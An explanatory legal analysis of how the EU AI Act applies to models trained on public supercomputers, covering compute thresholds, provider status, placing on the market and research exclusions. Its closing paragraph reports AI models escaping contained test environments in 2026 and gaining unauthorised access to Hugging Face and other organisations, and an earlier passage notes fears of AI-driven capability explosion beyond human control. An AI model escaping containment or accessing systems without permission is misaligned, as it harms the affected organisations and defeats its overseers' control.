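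The tender also requires the consortium that builds and runs the site to carry out the gigafactory project in compliance with the AI Act, and to handle data in the site's core systems in line with any requirements the Act imposes. These duties don't make every customer a provider under the Act or bring an excluded model back within its scope. The site's ready-made AI services will include tools for auditing compliance with laws such as the Act, which could help a small company that builds a product on a hosted model.

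In the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, the developers made the commitment themselves. If EUROPA failed to keep it, the organisers might have a remedy under the competition's rules, whatever the AI Office decided. Developers with an ordinary allocation should check their access agreement for a similar clause. Even without one, the Act applies to any model within its scope.

### Access labels and legal exclusions

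Labelling a grant of computing time "research" or "security" does not decide whether the AI Act applies to the model. The label is a condition of access to the machine, and the Joint Undertaking or a government awards the time based on an application, usually before training starts. The Act's exclusions depend on what the developer made the model for, how it is used and whether it has reached the market.

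In Case B, the start-up could receive free computing time from a research and innovation budget because the EU wants to support innovation by small companies. That wouldn't make its commercial model a purely scientific one.

By contrast, the public laboratory in Case D might miss the deadline for a research allocation and buy commercial capacity at the market price. Paying for the compute would not weaken its case for an exclusion, because it would still use the model only for internal research.

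Some public grants may make an exclusion harder to claim. EUROPA must make its model widely available to businesses, so it will be difficult to argue that the model exists solely for scientific research. The pre-market exclusion would cover the model only until its release. A group that wants to keep its model inside the laboratory should check whether the grant terms oblige it to publish the weights or only its findings.

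Security grants raise a similar problem. A dual-use project has civilian applications by definition, which conflicts with the word "exclusively" in the Act's security exclusion. If a company receives time for a model that can guide both military and delivery drones, the label on the grant may count against an exclusion. But when a ministry buys ordinary commercial time for a purely military project, the lack of a security label on the contract does not remove the exclusion.

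A laboratory could still use its application for computing time, together with records of what it actually did, as evidence that it developed a model solely for science. If a start-up described a future commercial product to win an SME allocation, its application could count against it if it later claimed the research exclusion. If a project changes direction, the developer may need the funder's permission to keep using the computing time, and will have to check separately whether the change brings the model under the Act.

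## Estimating a model's training compute against the Act's thresholds

A model's tier under the AI Act depends largely on how much computation is used to train it. A developer can estimate this before training starts, either from the model's design or from the number of chips and hours the training will need. The developer then compares the estimate with two thresholds, 10^23 floating-point operations for a general-purpose model and 10^25 for the presumption of systemic risk.

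### The 10^23 criterion

The lower figure comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025. The criterion covers models that generate language, including speech and computer code, and models that produce images or video from text.

The Commission chose the 10^23 threshold because the Act's preamble treats a model with at least a billion parameters and a large training set as general. Its estimates of the training compute for eight models of roughly that size ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23. The model with the most parameters, 3.8 billion, had the lowest estimate because its developer trained it on relatively little text.

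The consultation draft had proposed a threshold of 10^22 operations, according to *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the two versions. The Commission explained in a footnote that it raised the threshold to 10^23 because academic groups and non-profits had trained several of its original reference models purely for research, using fewer operations than that. It decided that these models did not represent the ones the Act should cover. Small academic models therefore often fall outside the rules without needing the research exclusion.

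The criterion is only indicative. A model trained with more than 10^23 operations is not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and a model below that threshold can be general-purpose if it is unusually capable. The Commission's examples of models outside the definition include a speech transcriber and a weather model, each trained with 10^24 operations. A climate institute could therefore use a great deal of EuroHPC time without becoming a provider of a general-purpose model.

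The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a developer that ignores the 10^23 figure should have a good argument about what its model can do.

### Whether the thresholds have changed

Neither figure has changed since July 2025, as far as the Commission's published texts show. In May 2026, the Commission's page for *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still had only the original version. The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 did not change the upper figure.

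The pressure is mainly to raise the upper threshold. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported before a meeting of national representatives in September 2025 that France and Germany wanted it raised to reduce the burden on their companies. An internal Commission note later listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

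*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommended a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. It argued that 10^25 would capture too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that regulators should concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced. But it also acknowledged that better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold over time, because they let developers reach the same capabilities with less compute.

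### What counts towards the total

The Commission counts compute more broadly for the upper threshold than for the lower one. For the 10^23 criterion, a developer counts only the operations that directly contribute to updating the model's parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, the developer must generally count all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including pre-training (the long initial run on a large body of data) and later fine-tuning.

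Training compute also includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data, unless that data is publicly accessible. If a laboratory generates 100 private examples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. Suppose it spends 8 × 10^24 operations on pre-training, 1.5 × 10^24 on fine-tuning and 10^24 on private synthetic data. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold even though pre-training alone was below it.

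Developers can leave out:

- tests that do not improve the model, such as evaluations and adversarial testing;
- exploratory research and failed experiments that helped only because people learned from them;
- the training of a larger "parent" model whose abilities the developer transfers to a smaller one, a technique known as distillation;
- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a language model's answers;
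- calculations that the computer repeats to save memory.

The distillation rule could matter a good deal to public laboratories because they could transfer abilities from a very large model to a small one without adding the large model's training compute to their own total. They would still have to count the compute used to generate any private synthetic data.

Under the Commission's approach, a developer that merges several models, or starts training from existing weights, must include the compute that produced those weights. Erben and colleagues suggested a more lenient rule for combined models that counts only the component with the most training compute. A combination of five models trained with 3 × 10^24 operations each would count as 1.5 × 10^25 operations under the Commission's approach, but 3 × 10^24 under theirs.

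Further training by the same provider also adds to the total. The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the large pre-training run starts as part of the same model's lifecycle, even after release. A university consortium that keeps improving one model through several grants therefore can't reset the compute count with each grant.

### Two ways to estimate compute

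For a standard language model, a developer can use this formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Processing each token during training takes about two operations per parameter, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, which gives the six in the formula.

This version is for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them, so Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the active parameters. Training a model with 400 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active for each token, takes about a tenth of the compute needed to train a dense model of the same size on the same text.

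The formula leaves out some computation that grows with text length, but the error is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10^25 operations from the simple formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed calculation.

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip could perform each second under ideal conditions. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the training run achieves, typically between 20% and 60% for language models. It is below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another.

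The Commission accepts either method if the developer believes its estimate is accurate to within 30% and documents its assumptions. The two methods usually give fairly similar estimates. Erben and colleagues preferred the hardware method for regulation because it is simple and does not require a company to disclose its model's design. They noted that compute providers could help verify such rough estimates. A public supercomputer centre should be well placed to do this, since it has to track how much of its allocation each project has used.

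### How long it takes to reach 10^25

Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, a common format for AI training. At 35% utilisation, a chip would perform about 1.26 × 10^18 operations an hour. Reaching 10^23 operations would therefore take about 79,000 chip-hours, and reaching 10^25 would take about 7.9 million.

JUPITER has about 6,000 nodes with four Nvidia GH200 chips each, according to slides from its German host institution in RIKEN's *FugakuNEXT 11th ApplicationSeminar* (2025). Each GH200 contains an H100 GPU, according to heise's *Jupiter Booster*. The European Commission's worked example uses a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second for an H100. At 35% utilisation, 24,000 such chips would perform 10^25 operations in about 14 days.

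The table applies the same utilisation to smaller shares of JUPITER and to the planned gigafactories. The gigafactory rows use the minimum capacities at opening and 10^15 operations per second per H100-equivalent.

| Capacity used | Chips | Days to reach 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| All of JUPITER | 24,000 | 14 |
| The EU's maximum share of JUPITER, 50% | 12,000 | 28 |
| The part of that share open to industrial AI, 30% | 3,600 | 93 |
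| A whole medium gigafactory | 25,000 | 13 |
| A whole large gigafactory | 40,000 | 8 |
| 17% of a medium gigafactory | 4,250 | 78 |
| Half of that 17% | 2,125 | 156 |

The last row is probably the most realistic for the EU's share of a medium site, because half the time public authorities buy there will go to ready-made services. Even then, one project would need all the remaining EU time for five months, which is longer than the two to four months that large training runs usually last, according to Erben and colleagues.

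Utilisation makes a big difference. A run on all of JUPITER would need about 24 days at 20% and 8 days at 60%.

The number format also affects how quickly a training run reaches a threshold. Many chips run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, and the Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. JUPITER can perform more than 40 × 10^18 8-bit operations per second, according to the same slides, so at 35% utilisation it would pass 10^25 operations in about 8 days. Training the same model on the same text takes roughly the same number of operations whatever the format, so using 8-bit numbers shortens the run without changing the model's tier.

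### What an ordinary allocation can train

The limits on EuroHPC access keep most projects below the upper threshold. These estimates again assume H100-class chips working with 16-bit numbers at 35% utilisation. Older chips would deliver less compute.

| Access route | Maximum chip-hours | Approximate compute |
|---|---|---|
| Fast Lane | 50,000 | 6.3 × 10^22 |
| AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects, with four GPUs per node | 360,000 | 4.5 × 10^23 |
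| Large Scale, on MareNostrum 5 | 4.1 million | 5.2 × 10^24 |

A start-up that trained a model from scratch with a Fast Lane allocation would usually stay below even the 10^23 criterion. Scientists could train a general-purpose model through the AI for Science route, but not one close to the 10^25 threshold. With the largest allocation on MareNostrum 5, a developer would need about 68% utilisation to reach 10^25, which is above the normal range. An efficient run with 8-bit numbers could just reach it, and a developer could also combine several allocations.

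### Models trained on EuroHPC machines

The best-known public language models trained on EuroHPC machines are all much smaller than one would expect of a model at the 10^25 FLOP threshold. They include Minerva, from Sapienza University in Rome, TildeOpen, from the Latvian language-technology company Tilde, and Salamandra and ALIA, both led by the Barcelona Supercomputing Center. The technical report *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) describes the largest model in EuroLLM, a multilingual family from a group of European universities and companies.

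The parameter and token counts below are rounded from the developers' published figures. The compute estimates apply the simple formula to pre-training, so they leave out fine-tuning and any private synthetic data.

| Model | Machine | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva-7B | Leonardo | 7.4 billion | 2.5 trillion | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| EuroLLM-9B | MareNostrum 5 | 9.2 billion | 4 trillion | 2.2 × 10^23 |
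| TildeOpen | LUMI | 30 billion | 2 trillion | 3.6 × 10^23 |
| EuroLLM-22B | MareNostrum 5 | 22 billion | 4 trillion | 5.3 × 10^23 |
| Salamandra-7B | MareNostrum 5 | 7.8 billion | 12.9 trillion | 6.0 × 10^23 |
| ALIA-40B | MareNostrum 5 | 40 billion | About 9 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 |

All six models exceed 10^23 FLOP and generate text, so they meet the Commission's criterion for a general-purpose model. Minerva-7B is so close to the threshold that the permitted 30% error could put it on either side. Salamandra-7B used more compute than TildeOpen despite having about a quarter of the parameters, because its developers trained it on more than six times as many tokens.

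None of the six models has crossed 10^25 FLOP. ALIA-40B, the largest of them, used less than a quarter of that. The limits on ordinary allocations make it unlikely that any other model trained on a EuroHPC machine had crossed the threshold by December 2026, though developers do not always publish enough information to check.

EUROPA, the consortium that won the Frontier AI Grand Challenge in June, has a better chance of crossing the 10^25 threshold. A dense model with 400 billion parameters would pass it after training on about 4.2 trillion tokens, roughly as many as EuroLLM-22B used. A sparse model with 40 billion active parameters would need about 42 trillion. The computing time EUROPA won may also limit the run. A 2.5% share of JUPITER for a year would provide about 6.6 × 10^24 operations at 35% utilisation and 16-bit precision, but EUROPA can also use other machines.

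### Cases A and B

The universities in Case A have a model with 30 billion parameters. Training it on 4 trillion tokens would take 6 × 30 billion × 4 trillion operations, or 7.2 × 10^23. This is about seven times the general-purpose criterion and about one-fourteenth of the systemic-risk threshold. Training would take around 570,000 chip-hours, so the consortium would need more than one AI for Science allocation. It could finish in about a day using all of JUPITER.

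The start-up in Case B might train a dense model with 400 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. That would take 2.4 × 10^25 operations and about 19 million chip-hours, more than four times the largest Large Scale allocation on MareNostrum 5. A medium gigafactory could finish the training in about 32 days if all of its chips were used.

If the start-up instead chose a mixture-of-experts design with 40 billion active parameters, training on the same number of tokens would require only 2.4 × 10^24 operations. The model would fall into the lower tier, and its training would fit within one Large Scale allocation. It might still be nearly as capable, which is one reason compute is not the Act's only criterion.

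### Rebutting the presumption

When a provider notifies the Commission that its model's training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, it can also submit arguments against the presumption. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a rebuttal is meant to be exceptional and must rest on the model's specific characteristics.

The burden of proof is on the provider. Its most direct argument is that the model is less capable than the most advanced models, and the European Commission expects benchmark results to support this. If training has not finished, the provider can submit forecasts based on smaller runs. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold. It does not accept safety measures as grounds for removing a model from the upper tier, because in its view the underlying risk remains and the provider must keep managing it.

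The start-up in Case B could reasonably argue that its model is not among the most advanced. It used 2.4 × 10^25 operations, fewer than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, and the Commission does not treat "most advanced" as a fixed level of capability. As the leading models improve, a provider just above 10^25 should find it easier to show that its model is behind them. But better algorithms might let the start-up get much more capability per operation than Meta did, so it would still need convincing test results showing that its model is less capable than the leading ones.

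Submitting these arguments does not suspend the extra duties. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and let it respond.

### Designating a model below the threshold

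The Commission can also designate a model that used less than 10^25 operations if it finds equivalent capabilities or impact. Recital 111 calls for an overall assessment, so no single measure has to be decisive.

Annex XIII of the Act, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the criteria. They include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, and the compute used, which the European Commission can infer from cost, time or energy consumption. The Commission must also consider test results, the types of input and output, and how autonomously the model can act. In its answers to common questions, the Commission says that autonomy or the use of tools can be decisive.

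Another criterion is a model's reach, and the Act presumes a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. The Commission must also consider the number of registered end-users.

Case A's model could therefore enter the upper tier if it became widely used or proved exceptionally capable, though neither seems likely for a model trained with 7.2 × 10^23 operations. Its reach would also be hard to measure, because people can download open weights without registering and companies can pass copies on. Account records would make it much easier to measure the reach of a model that thousands of businesses used through a gigafactory.

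A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but only with new and detailed evidence. The Commission must also publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets.

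## Who counts as the provider, and when a model reaches the market

Training compute determines which duties could apply to a model. Those duties fall on the model's provider, usually only once the model has reached the EU market. The main exception is the duty to notify the Commission of a very large training run, which can arise earlier. The Act applies to providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union" (Article 2(1)(a), as it appears in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up copy of the text by the law firm Osborne Clarke). A public body that isn't a provider, or whose model never reaches the market, doesn't need an exclusion.

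### The definition of a provider

The Act's definition of a provider covers public bodies, so a ministry or state university can be one. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the provider of a general-purpose model is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and also places it on the market under their own name or trademark.

A public training run can involve many organisations, most of which do not meet both parts of the definition.

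| Role | Is it the provider? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Funder that awards a grant or computing time | Normally no | The recipient develops and releases the model |
| Owner of the supercomputer | Not through ownership alone | It only supplies the hardware |
| Hosting site | Only if it also develops and releases the model | Running the machine is not enough |
| Consortium member | Usually no | The coordinator usually takes this role |
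| Consortium coordinator | Usually yes | The Commission treats it as the default |
| Contractor that trains a model for a client | Usually no, if the client releases it | The client had the model developed |
| Body that commissions a model and releases it under its own name | Yes | It meets both parts of the definition |
| Online repository that stores the weights | No | The developer that uploads the model is the provider |

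The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines give examples for coordinators, contractors, commissioning bodies and repositories, but not for funders or supercomputer centres, so the rows for those two follow from the wording of the definition. The repository example supports this reading, because if a website that distributes the finished weights isn't the provider, a computing centre that only supplied chip-hours is even less likely to be one.

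The Barcelona Supercomputing Center hosts MareNostrum 5 and led the development of Salamandra and ALIA on it. Hosting the machine doesn't make the centre responsible for models that other groups train there. But if the centre develops a model and places it on the market under its own name, it has the same duties as a company.

### Consortia

Many public models come from groups of institutions. When a consortium has several organisations develop a model and places it on the market, the European Commission usually regards the coordinator as the provider, though in some cases the consortium itself may be the provider. Domyn leads EUROPA, so it would probably be the provider of the model EUROPA is training.

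The Commission does not explain when responsibility would pass from the coordinator to the consortium. It seems most likely to pass if the consortium has its own legal personality and releases the model under its own brand. A group of universities bound only by a grant agreement would be hard to fine, which is a practical reason to hold the coordinator responsible.

This could surprise a university that agreed to coordinate a project mainly for administrative reasons. It would have to publish the training summary, even if its partners hold the records of where the data came from. It would also need a copyright policy for the model's entire lifecycle, including any further training after the grant ends. The partners can agree to share the work and costs, but a private agreement probably wouldn't change who is responsible to the Commission.

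### When the Commission or the Joint Undertaking could be the provider

A funder can set detailed conditions without becoming the provider. In the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, the organisers set a minimum model size, required open weights and offered computing time as a prize. Even if this counts as having a model developed, neither the Commission nor the Joint Undertaking will meet the second part of the definition if EUROPA releases the model under its own name.

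The Commission would become a provider if it hired a contractor to train a language model and then released the model as its own. The Joint Undertaking could become one in the same way. Joint branding would be harder to judge, because an EU logo on the release could identify a provider or only acknowledge funding.

If the Commission were the provider, it would supervise itself. Article 3(47) treats references to the AI Office as references to the Commission. For AI systems that EU institutions use, the European Data Protection Supervisor takes the place of the usual authorities. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* includes a recital that explains this arrangement for systems but confirms that the Commission has exclusive competence over general-purpose models.

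### Building on someone else's model

A team with limited compute may modify an existing model instead of training one from scratch. The European Commission considers such a team the provider of the modified model only if the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

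A start-up could exceed this threshold with quite a small allocation. A full Fast Lane grant provides about 6.3 × 10^22 operations at the utilisation assumed earlier, and a third of Minerva-7B's training compute is about 3.7 × 10^22. A start-up that used its whole grant for further training of Minerva-7B could therefore become a provider. If it used the grant for further training of EuroLLM-22B instead, it would stay well below that model's threshold of about 1.8 × 10^23.

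If the team can't find out or estimate how much compute the original model used, the limit is a third of the general threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^22 operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and 3.3 × 10^24 for one with systemic risk. Public developers can help others estimate this compute by publishing their models' parameter and token counts.

A team that becomes a provider this way has to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it added. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, and the team must notify the Commission and meet the additional duties for models with systemic risk. In 2025 the Commission thought that few modifications would reach the one-third threshold.

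These rules apply only to a team that is separate from the original provider and not acting on its behalf. A university that independently fine-tunes its consortium's model would probably count as separate if the coordinator was the provider. If the consortium itself was the provider, the university's status is less clear. Control over the weights may also matter. A gigafactory customer that fine-tunes a hosted model through an interface, without receiving the weights, may not legally count as the one modifying it.

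A company can become the provider of a model it neither trained nor modified. If a foreign developer clearly rules out any use of its model on the EU market, but a European start-up builds the model into a product and sells it there, the Commission would regard the start-up as the model's provider.

### What it means to reach the market

Under Articles 3(9) and 3(10), a model reaches the EU market when someone first supplies it there for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not they charge for it.

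The European Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include uploading it to a public repository, copying it onto a customer's own machines and offering it through a cloud service, a chatbot or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software use the model. A developer can therefore place a model on the market without giving anyone the weights. A start-up would do so if it offered its model to businesses only as a hosted service at a gigafactory.

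### Whether a university's free release is commercial

The Commission's repository example contains no exception for universities, but the Commission wants its examples interpreted in line with the Blue Guide, its general guide to EU product rules. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) quotes the relevant passages. Pistillo works at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and wrote the paper for a legal commentary on the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

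The Blue Guide defines commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context. Non-profit organisations can also engage in it, depending on circumstances such as how regularly they supply products, what the products are like and what the supplier intends.

A university would have a good case if it published a single experimental model alongside a paper so that other scientists could check the results. Its case would be much weaker if it released a new version every year, tuned the model to work as an office assistant and told its funder that companies would adopt it.

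Universities could also argue from the wording of Article 3(10) that a free release is not always commercial, because otherwise the phrase "in the course of a commercial activity" would add nothing to the definition. They could cite the preamble to the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which generally treats free and open-source software from non-profit organisations as outside a business-related context, unless they supply it in the course of a commercial activity, for example in exchange for a price. They could also point out that the Commission disregarded small research-only models from non-commercial groups when it set its 10^23 criterion.

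Neither of the last two points is decisive. The directive covers liability for defective products, and Pistillo cites it as an example of an approach that differs from the AI Act's. The Commission disregarded those small models but did not promise to disregard larger ones from the same kinds of groups.

The Act's lighter duties for open-source models support the opposite view. They apply only if the provider doesn't make money from access to the model, so the EU's legislators evidently thought that giving a model away could still place it on the market. This doesn't settle the matter for universities. Companies also give models away, often to attract customers for other services, so the lighter duties would have a use even if purely academic releases fell outside the Act.

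A university that allows commercial use of its model should probably expect the European Commission to treat the release as placing the model on the market. A research-only licence would help the university argue that the release was not commercial, but the Commission does not accept such a licence as open-source. If the university lost the argument, it would therefore not qualify for the lighter duties that apply to open-source models. Offering the model free to academics while charging companies would make the release very hard to describe as non-commercial.

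### Internal use under Recital 97

A model may also count as placed on the market when only its developer uses it. *Recital 97* contains four statements that bear on this:

1. If a provider builds its own model into its own AI system and puts that system into service, the model should count as placed on the market.
2. The duties for models should not apply when a provider uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights.
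3. General-purpose models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations" under the Act.
4. The definition of a general-purpose model should not cover a model that its developer uses solely for research, development and prototyping before placing it on the market.

Putting a system into service includes the provider's own use of it, so the rule about building a model into a system could apply to much internal use. For example, it could apply when a research institute adds a chat window to its language model and gives its staff access, because the recital lists a user interface as an example of a component that can turn a model into a system.

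The statement about internal processes limits this effect. If the institute's staff used the chatbot only to search old meeting notes, the duties for models should not apply. If the institute used the same model to shortlist job applicants, the exception would not cover it, because that use affects people's rights. The exception would probably not cover a public hospital that used its own model to write discharge letters either, because that use is probably essential to a service for patients.

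The European Commission's guidelines follow the recital. Their examples of placing a model on the market include internal use that is essential for providing a product or service to third parties, or that affects the rights of people in the EU.

*Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, calls the rule about building a model into a system a "legal fiction", because the law treats the model as placed on the market even though the provider never offered it separately. The firm criticised the Commission for quoting the rule without explaining its limits. For example, it is unclear whether a few lines of code that let a researcher send questions to a model are enough to create a system and put it into service.

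The word "always" in the statement about systemic risk causes a larger problem. Because it comes straight after the exception for internal processes, it may mean that the most advanced models never benefit from that exception. A narrower reading relies on the word "relevant", since duties that begin when a model reaches the market would not yet be relevant to one that has not reached it.

The narrower reading fits the articles better. A model with systemic risk must first be a general-purpose model, and Article 3(63) excludes from that definition models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. A recital can't remove that exclusion. The broader reading better serves the purpose of the systemic-risk rules, since a very capable model can cause harm while its developer is still the only user.

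### The dispute over internal deployment

Pistillo uses the term "internal deployment" for a developer making a model or system available for use within its own organisation. This may be temporary, as when OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. One potentially concerning internal use, according to Pistillo, is designing and training the next generation of models. He cites researchers who fear that this could set off an explosion in AI capabilities and leave people unable to understand, audit or control the technology.

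For AI systems, the Act's text strongly supports him. The Act applies to providers that put systems into service, including for their own use. It also applies to deployers in the EU, meaning organisations that use AI systems under their own authority. The definition of a deployer contains no exception for an organisation that built the system itself. The Act can also apply to providers and deployers outside the EU if someone uses the system's output in the EU.

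The main objection is that an organisation has no duties as a model provider if it only uses its own model. Article 2(1)(a) refers to placing systems on the market or putting them into service, but for general-purpose models it refers only to placing them on the market. The EU's legislators could easily have added "putting into service" for models, but they did not.

One of Pistillo's three replies is to read "placing on the market" broadly enough to include use within the provider's own business. He notes that a 2023 EU regulation defines "in the course of a commercial activity" as including use in a trader's own business. But he accepts that this reading would remove most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service. Article 3(11), on putting into service, refers to use "in the Union", whereas Article 3(10) refers to use "on the Union market", which suggests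 that a market requires more than a developer using its own product.

He finds a reply based on Recital 97 more persuasive. A model can do little by itself, so a developer that wants to automate research or coding will usually connect it to tools, data and an interface. This makes the model part of a system, and once the developer puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. Only models that a developer never builds into a working system would remain outside the Act on this ground.

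The remaining reply is that the Act would be inconsistent if it covered internal systems built on narrow models but not those built on general-purpose models, because it would leave out the more capable and potentially more dangerous systems. Pistillo himself notes a possible answer, that the EU may have intended lighter rules for general-purpose models than for systems.

The argument from Recital 97 is the best of the three, but it relies heavily on a recital. Under Article 3(10), a model reaches the Union market only if someone supplies it there in the course of a commercial activity, and a laboratory that uses its own model doesn't obviously supply it to anyone. A recital cannot override an article, and Pistillo himself relies on that limit when he rejects a generous reading of another recital, on scientific research.

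A court could therefore accept the recital as explaining what "placing on the market" means, or reject it as extending the article. Until the Court of Justice decides, the Commission's position matters most in practice. Because the Commission quotes the rule in its guidelines and lists some internal uses as examples of placing on the market, a public laboratory shouldn't assume that keeping the weights private is enough to avoid placing a model on the market.

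### The two conditions in Cases A to D

The universities in Case A developed the model together and published it, so their coordinator is probably the provider. The coordinator's best argument is that the release was not commercial. That is hard to argue for a 30-billion-parameter model that any company can download and build into a product, particularly if the universities promoted it to businesses or plan regular updates. The argument is reasonable if they released the model once, to support a scientific paper, and a court might accept it even if the Commission did not.

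In Case B, the start-up is the provider because it developed the model and released it under its own name. The public body that supplied the free computing time is not a provider. Although the weights are free, the release is business-related because the start-up is publishing its main product to win users or investors. It places the model on the market when it first makes the weights available in the EU.

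In Case C, the defence ministry meets the first part of the definition of a provider because it has had a model developed. It neither sells nor publishes the model, so whether it meets the second part depends on how it uses the model. If it builds the model into a planning tool for its officers, it puts a system into service for its own use, and under Recital 97 the model may count as placed on the market. The ministry could argue that planning is a purely internal process. That argument would be weaker if the tool also selected people for surveillance, because their rights would be at stake. The argument might also fail if the model had systemic risk.

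The ministry's contractor may also be a provider. The Commission's examples of placing on the market include copying a model onto a customer's infrastructure. If the contractor supplied a model that it had already developed and marketed under its own name, it would be the provider. If it trained a new model solely on the ministry's behalf and did not brand it, the ministry would more likely be the provider. The company operating the gigafactory would not be the provider merely because it rented out the chips.

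The public laboratory in Case D has developed a model but has not released it. If its researchers only examine the weights and run experiments on them, they have probably not put a system into service. The model would then remain off the market even under Pistillo's approach, and the laboratory would not be a provider.

The laboratory's position would change if it turned the model into a coding assistant for its staff. It would then be using a system of its own, so the model might count as placed on the market. An ordinary model used in this way would probably fall under the exception for purely internal processes. But this one took more than 10^25 operations to train, and on the broader reading of "always" the exception would not apply. Article 3(63) might not help either, because it excludes only models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The laboratory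 would then have to rely on the research exclusion in Article 2(6).

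## The exclusion for scientific research

If the laboratory in Case D turns its model into a coding assistant for its staff, it may have to rely on the research exclusion in Article 2(6). This exclusion applies only to systems and models built and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. The pre-market exclusion in Article 2(8) and the closing words of Article 3(63), which defines a general-purpose model, also protect research, although news reports often refer to a single research exemption. The three provisions cover different things and stop applying at different times.

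### What each provision covers

Article 2(6) excludes a system or model from the Act because of its purpose, while Article 2(8) excludes work on a system or model, whatever its purpose, until the result is placed on the market or put into service. Article 3(63) defines general-purpose models to exclude those used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, so the duties for providers of general-purpose models don't apply during that period.

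| | Article 2(6) | Article 2(8) | Article 3(63), closing words |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | A system or model, and its output | Work on a system or model | A model |
| Kind of research | Scientific only | Any, including product development | Research, development or prototyping |
| When it starts | When someone develops the system or model for science alone | When the work starts | When the developer uses the model for such work |
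| When it ends | When the system or model gains another purpose | On the market or in service | On the market |
| Can it continue after release? | In theory | No | No |

A company can therefore train a commercial model under Article 2(8) without claiming any scientific purpose. A developer needs Article 2(6) only once its system or model is in use or on the market.

Article 3(63) is also slightly broader than Recital 97, which explains it. The recital limits the exception to models used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping, but the article does not contain the word "sole". A laboratory that occasionally used an unreleased research model to summarise its meetings could argue that the exception still applies.

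### Where the pre-market exclusion ends

Under Recital 25, the pre-market exclusion also covers product-oriented research. If that research results in a system within the Act's scope, the provider must comply once the system is placed on the market or put into service.

It is less clear whether Article 2(8) covers all the work before that point. Pistillo divides development into three stages (planning and experiments, pre-training, and post-training) and thinks the exclusion could cover all of them or only some. Article 2(8) refers to "any" research, testing or development activity, which suggests that it covers them all. But according to Soares in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026), the Commission says the duties for models with systemic risk apply from the start of the large pre-training run until the model is retired.

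These positions are compatible if the developer eventually releases the model. The provider might then have to show that it had assessed and reduced the risks during development, even though the AI Office could not have enforced those duties at the time. If the developer never places the model on the market, the duties never arise. The duty to notify the Commission of a very large training run is harder to explain this way, because it can fall due before release.

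The exclusion in Article 2(8) probably doesn't apply again when a university fine-tunes a model it has already released, because the Commission treats the fine-tuning as part of the same model's lifecycle. The exclusion would apply again to work on a new model with its own large pre-training run.

The pre-market exclusion in Article 2(8) expressly does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines this as temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment. A university that tries out a tutoring assistant in ten schools therefore can't rely on the exclusion for the trial, even if it has not released the assistant. The Act has separate rules for real-world trials of high-risk systems.

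In the summer of 2026, several models reached outside computers during tests that their developers meant to keep contained. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models escaped from their test environments during cybersecurity evaluations in July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) notes that an internal research model that OpenAI had never released played the largest confirmed part. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three other organisations.

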